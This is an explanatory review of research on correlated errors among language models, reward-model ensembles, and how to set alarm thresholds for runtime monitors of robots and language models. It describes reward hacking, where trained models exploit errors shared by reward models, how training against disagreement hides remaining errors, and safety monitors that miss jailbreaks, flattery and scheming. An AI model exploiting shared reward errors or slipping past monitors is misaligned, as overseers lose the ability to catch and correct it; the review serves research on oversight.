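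## Errors that language models share

A second language model can expose the first one's mistake only if it does not make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two wrong answers matched on questions both models got wrong.

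Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would match a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. On average, they matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues measured the models' errors against their own ratings of 450 résumé-job pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

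More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, the fitted match rate is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds 5 points, while being from the same company adds 7 and having the same architecture adds 8.

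The match rates show that models' errors coincide, but the questions could be partly responsible. Test writers include wrong options because they are tempting, so two students who had never met would probably also match more than a third of the time, the rate expected from random choice.

### Separating shared error from accuracy

Overall agreement is harder to interpret than agreement on errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

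κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all questions. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and each question has k options, then

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

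A κ of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models are always certain of their answers to four-option questions and agree on 90% of them. If each model is right on 90% of the questions, chance agreement is 81.3% and κ is 0.46. If each is right on only 50%, chance agreement is 33.3% and κ is 0.85.

Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with the models' capability, so the trend in Kim and colleagues' data is not just a by-product of accuracy. But the formula for chance agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so κ also rises when one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

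Shared errors also distort grading, because a model marking another's answers accepts mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark two models' written answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen had got 41% right and Llama 51%.

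*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average may include questions that only one model got wrong, which would count as full agreement and raise the figure. The models' majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

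The majority vote was still about 10 points more accurate than the average model, which was right 74.6% of the time. But if 15 models of that average accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

### How many models a panel is worth

The loss from correlated errors can be expressed as an effective number of independent models. Suppose the errors of n models all have variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

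m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, m equals n, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one model. For any ρ above 0, m cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many models the panel includes.

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed the 154 questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation was then 0.78.

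This correlation means that averaging the three forecasts helps little, but it overstates how far the models share mistakes, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. For example, two forecasters might pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, their errors still have a correlation of 0.86. If two forecasters both gave 70% to events that happen 70% of the time, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither had made a mistake.

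Other results in the study are better evidence of shared bias. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The website's human forecasters had about half the squared error of the best model, so much of the models' error was avoidable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. They were all wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent ones.

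| Panel | Members | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Product data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* together outperformed every individual judge, while Kohli's nine did about as well as their best member on one data set and worse on two others. The effective number also depends on what the panel is used for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two when the question was whether each judgement was right, and between 2.3 and 3.8 when the aim was to estimate how people's answers were distributed. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that an average over all questions can hide the value of a check that helps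 only in a few close votes.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β. A vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, can be right on at most a fraction 1 − β of the questions.

Chen compares two cases to prove that pairwise correlations do not determine β. Each case has three models, and each model is wrong half the time. In the first case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest. In the second, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent, so ρ is zero and the effective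 number is three. But β is zero in the first case and 25% in the second.

Chen then measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because there were so few of these shared failures, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%.

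The format of the questions greatly affected how many failures the models shared. Chen gave 18 models 79 graduate-level science questions without the answer options, and all 18 failed on 10 of them. In multiple-choice form, these questions had produced almost no failures shared by all the models. Guessing is a likely reason, because if 18 models guess at random among four options, at least one is right 99.4% of the time. A panel of five language models graded the free answers, and the number of shared failures ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many graders had to accept an answer.

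β makes a check based on disagreement look worse than it is, because it also counts failures in which the models give different wrong answers, and those still produce a warning.

Chen also compared different models with repeated answers from one model. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than three answers from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the majority vote of three scored 10 points lower on average than the best member on the harder benchmark, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. This may also have happened in the Colombian test.

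### Measuring false agreement

When two models accept the same false claim, comparing them produces no warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate pair can therefore be better than a more diverse one.

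Their experiments also suggest that pairing models from different families does little to reduce false agreement. They tested 15 open-weight models on five data sets, partly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes had less false agreement than the models' own text answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated.

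It is sometimes possible to prove without labels that two models agree on a falsehood. Gorbett and colleagues pair claims so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. Suppose that on 100 such pairs, two models both accept the false claim 10 times, and in six of those cases both also accept the true one. The six contradictions prove that the models agree on a falsehood in at least 6% of pairs. In the other four cases, both models accept only the false claim, which can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels.

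On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted in their text answers was false. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. Checking for contradictions is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, because it can miss nearly all their shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on to between 0.64 and 0.66 on data sets it had not seen. Ordinary probes trained to separate true claims from false ones did better on familiar data, at 0.90. This suggests that the way to find shared errors is to use a more accurate truth probe, and that studying how two models agree adds little.

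### Reward models that all like the same bad answer

Errors that several models share do more damage when a language model is trained on their combined output. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, including bad ones that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking.

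*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested whether using several reward models would prevent overoptimisation. Two of its methods penalise disagreement, one by using the lowest score in the ensemble and the other by lowering the average when the scores vary. An ensemble almost always did better than one reward model. When the system chose the highest-scoring of many answers, neither method showed any overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. However, these tests measured the quality of answers with another, "gold" reward model rather than human judgement.

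Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

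On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed about answers that a language model had optimised to score highly with one of them. Reward models from the same pretraining run as that one rated these answers more highly than reward models from other runs did. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time.

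Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles from a single pretraining run, and both did better than a single reward model. Separate pretraining probably helps because a network learns most of its features of language at that stage. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it which of these features to reward. Five reward models fine-tuned from one network start with the same features, so they can all rely on the same misleading feature.

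Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not prevent all reward hacking. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats, and summarization models wrote summaries that were too long when rewarded for quality and too short when rewarded for factual accuracy. The reward models had all learned from the same preference data, so an accidental pattern in that data could cause the same error in all of them.

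Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why adding reward models doesn't remove an error they all share. In the standard form of training with a reward model, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If every reward model overrates an answer by b, so does their average, and training makes that answer too likely by a factor of e^(b/λ) relative to a correctly rated one. With b = 1, the factor is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and about 55 for λ = 0.25. They prove that a large enough ensemble does as well as the ideal reward if the errors average out to zero, which a shared error does not.

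Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small scoring layers on one network and reports that this also reduced reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which reward models with their own added weights resisted hacking better than ones that differed only in the scoring layer. This fits the explanation above, because models with their own added weights can differ in their features as well as in how they score them.

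### Where the shared errors come from

Spiro suggests that models may err together because they learn from much of the same text, receive similar training from human feedback and have similar architectures, but the forecasting data cannot separate these causes. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment. When they changed only the pretraining seed, the models disagreed more, so sharing a pretrained network is one cause of shared errors. But all five copies learned from the same web pages, so the experiment does not measure the effect of shared text.

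Training on another model's outputs could also pass on its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. We cannot tell from matching answers how a link arose. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without another model's outputs, which none of these studies did.

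Some shared failures come from missing information. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four systems to search company filings for debt covenants, which are promises to lenders such as keeping a financial ratio within a threshold. Other language models then read a sample of the complete filings and found a threshold in 16 of 220 filings where all four systems had found none. In all 16, the text given to the systems did not include the clause. A fifth system with the same input would probably have missed these clauses too, however different its training. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test also depended on a document that the models did not receive.

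Misleading questions also cause shared errors. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed two questions whose answers were "both" or "none". In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in a science test and found that part of GPT models' apparent confidence came from the position of an answer. Ding also found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. If models from different companies prefer the same position, they could agree for reasons unrelated to the subject of the question.

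Kohli tested how much of the correlation comes from difficult items, measuring difficulty by disagreement among the 100 human labels. Difficulty did not account for 66% to 87% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, depending on the data set. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the agreed human labels. Two human raters had initially agreed less with each other than the models did. If ambiguous excerpts fully explained the models' lower agreement with the human labels, the models should also have disagreed with one another about those excerpts.

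A faulty answer key can make correct models appear to share an error. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong. These faulty answers could account for at most 4% of the apparent errors of a model that is marked wrong on half the questions, but up to 40% for a model marked wrong on 5%. This could explain part of why accurate models seem more alike. Manrique and colleagues found that one of their ten hardest questions was flawed, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

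Faulty answer keys explain only some of these shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' text answers on a set of simple, carefully checked facts, slightly higher than the 0.24 on their data set with the least reliable labels. Chen kept only programming problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader, and all 18 models still failed on 5 of the 63.

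### What disagreement is still worth

Shared errors make agreement between models less reassuring, but they don't necessarily make disagreement less informative. When two models have equal error rates and choose between two possible answers, as the hospital's classifiers do, each is wrong in half of their disagreements. Correlation therefore reduces the number of useful warnings without making each one less reliable.

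Disagreement can still miss many errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Results were better in Kohli's study, where the majority was wrong on 9% of the 319 items on which the nine judges were unanimous, compared with 37% of the other 681. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of these they did not all choose the same wrong label.

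Agreement can also be informative when models report finding something but not when they report finding nothing. When all four systems in the covenant study found a threshold, the later readers confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. Most of the errors the systems shared were missed thresholds.

The usefulness of disagreement as a warning depends on which models disagree. In the Colombian test, the best model got 29 questions wrong, and at least one other model was right on 24 of these. Flagging every question on which any models disagreed would therefore have caught at least 83% of the best model's errors. But on 205 of the 305 questions, some models were right and others wrong, and the best model was wrong on only 12% of those, barely more than its overall error rate of 9.5%. Most of the flags would have come from weaker models' mistakes.

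Disagreement is least reliable as a warning when a model is trained against it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as training moved the language model away from its original behaviour, so disagreement revealed the distribution shift. But training that penalises disagreement favours answers that all the reward models score highly, including bad ones. A growing share of the remaining errors are then ones that disagreement cannot reveal.

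## Setting a threshold and deciding what the alarm triggers

Even when a disagreement score tracks error well, a user has to choose a threshold for the alarm and decide what happens when the score exceeds it.

Most users have many recordings of normal operation and few of the faults they want to catch, so they usually set the threshold on these clean recordings. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (Zhu, Li and Tang, 2026) does this to detect robot commands that stay within the allowed limits but have the wrong meaning, for example because the software has swapped two axes. It sets thresholds that 2.5% of clean scores should exceed. On new clean data, its three scores raised false alarms on 2.6% to 3.2% of steps, and the best score caught 65% of the faults.

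A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, a safety classifier caught an average of 34% of unsafe conversations across eight test sets when its threshold flagged 0.5% of ordinary safe ones. It caught 39% when the threshold flagged 1% of safe conversations, and 44% when it flagged 2%.

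### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a robot's steps are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of them with false alarms on 12.8% of clean steps, the average rate for ACTI in the comparison with clean twins. In 10,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 faulty ones and raises 1,267 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 1,362 alarms, or 7%, are real. In general,

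share of alarms that are real = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of steps that are faulty, h is the share of faulty steps caught and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to fall to about 1%.

An alarm that is right 7% of the time can still be useful. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a fault is more than about 13 times the harm of a needless response. A short pause before a robot lifts a glass might meet that condition, but asking a person to review every alarm might not.

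### Waiting for several alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after several alarms in a row. The table assumes that a fault lasts until the detector catches it, and that an alarm on one step doesn't change the chance of an alarm on the next.

| Alarms required in a row | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Average steps to catch a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 7% | 1.1 |
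| 2 | 1.6% | 36% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 81% | 3.3 |

The improvement is large and the delay is small, but in practice false alarms tend to cluster. ACTI's score is an average over the last 20 steps, so two consecutive scores share 19 of them. If false alarms came in runs of ten, requiring three in a row would remove only the first two of each run. The false-alarm rate would fall only to 10.2%, and about 8% of alarms would be real. Requiring three alarms from scores that don't overlap would add 40 steps, and a slow drift in the clean scores could still make false alarms cluster. Before relying on repeated alarms, a user should measure how long runs of false ones last. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this for language models by reporting the average length of a run of false alarms.

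Requiring two different signals to agree can reduce false alarms without a waiting period. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the robot's observations score as unusual and its planned actions score as uncertain. It caught 91% of failures. A version that needed only one of the two signals caught all of them but raised false alarms very often.

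An alarm that comes too late to be useful can still score well in an evaluation. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared FIPER with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. Successful attempts in these tests stopped at success, while failed ones usually ran on, so a long attempt was probably a failure. On the block-pushing task PushT, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone) was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, but it never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms. Among PushT attempts still running a quarter of the way through, FIPER scored 0.53, close to guessing. Li, Fan and colleagues add that a separate controlled study is needed to find out whether acting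 on an alarm helps, because detection scores don't measure this.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The user first collects n normal examples that played no part in training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The user then picks α, the share of normal examples that the detector should accept, and calculates

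k = (n + 1)α, rounded up

The threshold is the k-th lowest score. With 99 examples and an α of 90%, k is 90, so the detector raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the 90th lowest.

The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however the detector calculates the score. With too few old examples, the alarm never sounds. With eight, for example, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite.

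The 90% acceptance rate is an average over possible calibration sets. Seo and colleagues used only 30 recordings to calibrate their Jenga robot. With 30 examples and a 90% target, a threshold's actual acceptance rate has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

Steps within one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before. Limiting false alarms per step may also be too weak, since a 1% rate would interrupt 99% of normal 500-step runs if false alarms were independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore treats each run as one example and uses its highest score. Seo and colleagues found that using the highest score made the threshold too high to catch many unfamiliar steps. For a task in which a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, they instead calibrated on the 95th percentile of each run's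 scores. At least 95% of new normal runs should then have alarms on no more than 5% of their steps. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold change over time to allow for scores that drift during normal runs.

None of these guarantees limits the share of errors that the detector misses. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy them. With an α of 90%, it would flag 10% of normal steps and 10% of faulty ones.

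Yu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with their simulated vehicle, whose world model responds too weakly to steering near an obstacle. They calibrated several scores, including the distance from a predicted state to the most similar recorded ones. The model's errors grew as the steering departed further from the recordings, but this distance stayed below the 90% threshold on average across the whole range, so the detector missed the errors even though its calibration was valid for familiar driving. Zhu and colleagues also found that the share of faults caught can vary greatly between data sets. On two other collections of robot recordings, their method caught only 2% to 12% of them.

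### Choosing a threshold by its results

The best way to choose between thresholds is to measure what happens when a robot acts on them. Yu and colleagues did this in simulation for the block-plucking task. The next table gives the results of 1,000 attempts at each threshold with their retrained world model.

| Familiar steps accepted (α) | Actions replaced | Failed | Unfinished | Completed safely |
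|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 79.7% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 10% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 90.8% |

The strictest threshold was a poor choice because it left three times as many attempts unfinished as the middle one and prevented almost no additional failures. The choice between the other two depends on how much worse it is to topple the stack than to leave the task unfinished.

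### Stopping

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) proposes an emergency stop when a world model's predictions differ too much from what the robot observes. At each step, the model predicts the next 16 steps. Once these have passed, the score is the average difference between prediction and observation.

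The score rose after several sudden changes. When gravity increased by 50%, a simulated walking figure kept falling, and each fall raised the error. When a real drone was hit with a broomstick, the error rose sharply, then returned to normal as the drone regained its balance. An emergency stop might have made the drone's situation worse.

Another test shows why a fixed threshold can be hard to set. A simulated arm picked up a ball and held it, and then a change to its elbow joint imitated a defect. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball, so any threshold low enough to catch the defect would also have stopped normal work. A threshold that varied with the stage of the task might have avoided this. These experiments measured the warning but did not test whether stopping would help.

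Stopping is less risky when nothing is moving. The early stopping in SC3-Eval, for example, only ends a simulation.

### Avoiding uncertain states

A safety filter lets the robot continue but replaces actions that seem dangerous. Seo and colleagues' filter checks every proposed action. If the action could lead to a known kind of failure, or the ensemble's disagreement about its result exceeds the threshold, the robot follows a fallback policy trained inside the world model to avoid both outcomes.

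In 1,000 simulated block-plucking attempts, the filter reduced failures from 41% to 20% and raised safe completions from 58% to 72%, but unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. A filter that considered only known failures failed 30% of the time, so responding to disagreement accounted for about half of the improvement. A version that did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but it left 28% of attempts unfinished and completed only 54% safely, fewer than with no filter.

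Yu and colleagues tested similar filters on the same task with a different policy. Failures fell from 24.3% to 19.6% with an ordinary world model and to 15.0% with one they trained to respond more strongly to actions. The threshold accepted 90% of familiar steps in both cases, so the additional improvement came from a better model rather than a stricter alarm.

Disagreement did worse in their obstacle test, where the filter corrected a vehicle that steered at random. With the ordinary world model, the ensemble filter replaced 46% of actions, but only 38% of the drives were safe. Another filter, which used a learned measure of how typical each predicted state was, replaced 31% of actions, and 91% of the drives were safe. Yu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members agreed on very unfamiliar inputs.

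### Asking a person or a stronger model

Seo and colleagues add a rule for when the filter has no reliable action to choose. If the ensemble also disagrees too much about the fallback action, the robot halts and asks a person for help. In their Jenga examples, the robot kept working when only the blocks' colour changed but halted when the camera images looked very different from the training data. They do not report how often the rule was right.

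The CoinRun experiments did measure results, and there asking the mentor at random worked at least as well as using any of the detectors.

With language models, the helper can be a larger model, as in Wei and colleagues' code checker. The savings over using the larger model for every query depend on how many queries the system passes on. If the larger model costs ten times as much per query and the alarm sounds on 13.6% of queries, as in the base-rate example, the total is about 2.4 times the cost of the small model alone and less than a quarter of the cost of sending everything to the larger model, before adding the cost of the check. A human reviewer would have to look at about 14 flagged cases to find each real error.

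### What the checks cost

The cost depends mainly on the size of the models and on whether they have to generate anything.

| Check | Measured or approximate cost |
|---|---|
| ACTI: two small networks | 1.7 microseconds per step |
| PEDM: an ensemble with sampled predictions | 222 microseconds per step |
| Seo and colleagues: small ensemble added to a world model | Under 0.1 seconds per step for both; 2–4 GB of memory for the ensemble |
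| WISE: four generated plans with video | 3.5 times the running time of one plan |
| Cross-model perplexity | One pass through a second language model |
| Self-consistency with ten answers | About ten times the generation of one answer |

The first two figures come from *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that acts 20 times a second has 50,000 microseconds per step, so either detector would fit easily, but a delay of 0.1 seconds would not. Some checks also have to wait for evidence, however fast the computer is. For example, Domberg and Schildbach's score is complete only 16 steps after the prediction.

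### A cheaper detector of unfamiliar inputs

A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs without comparing two models. The language-model benchmark tested one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a cloud of other points, allowing for the cloud's shape. For a single number, it is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Here the points are a safety classifier's internal activations, and the cloud comes from safe training conversations. The classifier already calculates these activations, so the detector adds very little computation.

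One of the benchmark's eight sets of unsafe conversations resembles the training data. The other seven contain kinds of failure absent from the training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and scheming. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a single classifier caught 31.3% of the unfamiliar failures on average. An ensemble of five classifiers caught 29.5%, despite taking five times the computation. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the single classifier's score raised its result to 38.1%, a useful gain. Averaged over all eight sets, adding the distance raised the share caught from 38.8% to 44.8%, but doubling the allowed false alarms to 2% raised it almost as much, to 44.1%.

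Measuring unfamiliarity can also partly make up for a classifier's small size. A classifier with 1.5 billion parameters caught 29.9% of the unfamiliar failures when its score also included the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how surprising the text was to another language model. A classifier with 32 billion parameters caught 28.5% on its own. Every method missed almost all failures of some kinds. For example, the Mahalanobis version caught less than 2% of the answers containing insecure code.

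The main drawback is false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. In the benchmark's test on safe conversations translated into Swahili, the Mahalanobis version flagged 98.4% of them, while the single classifier and the ensemble flagged none. The 1% limit on false alarms applied only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. Developers can repeat this for other harmless inputs, but someone first has to confirm that the alarms are false.
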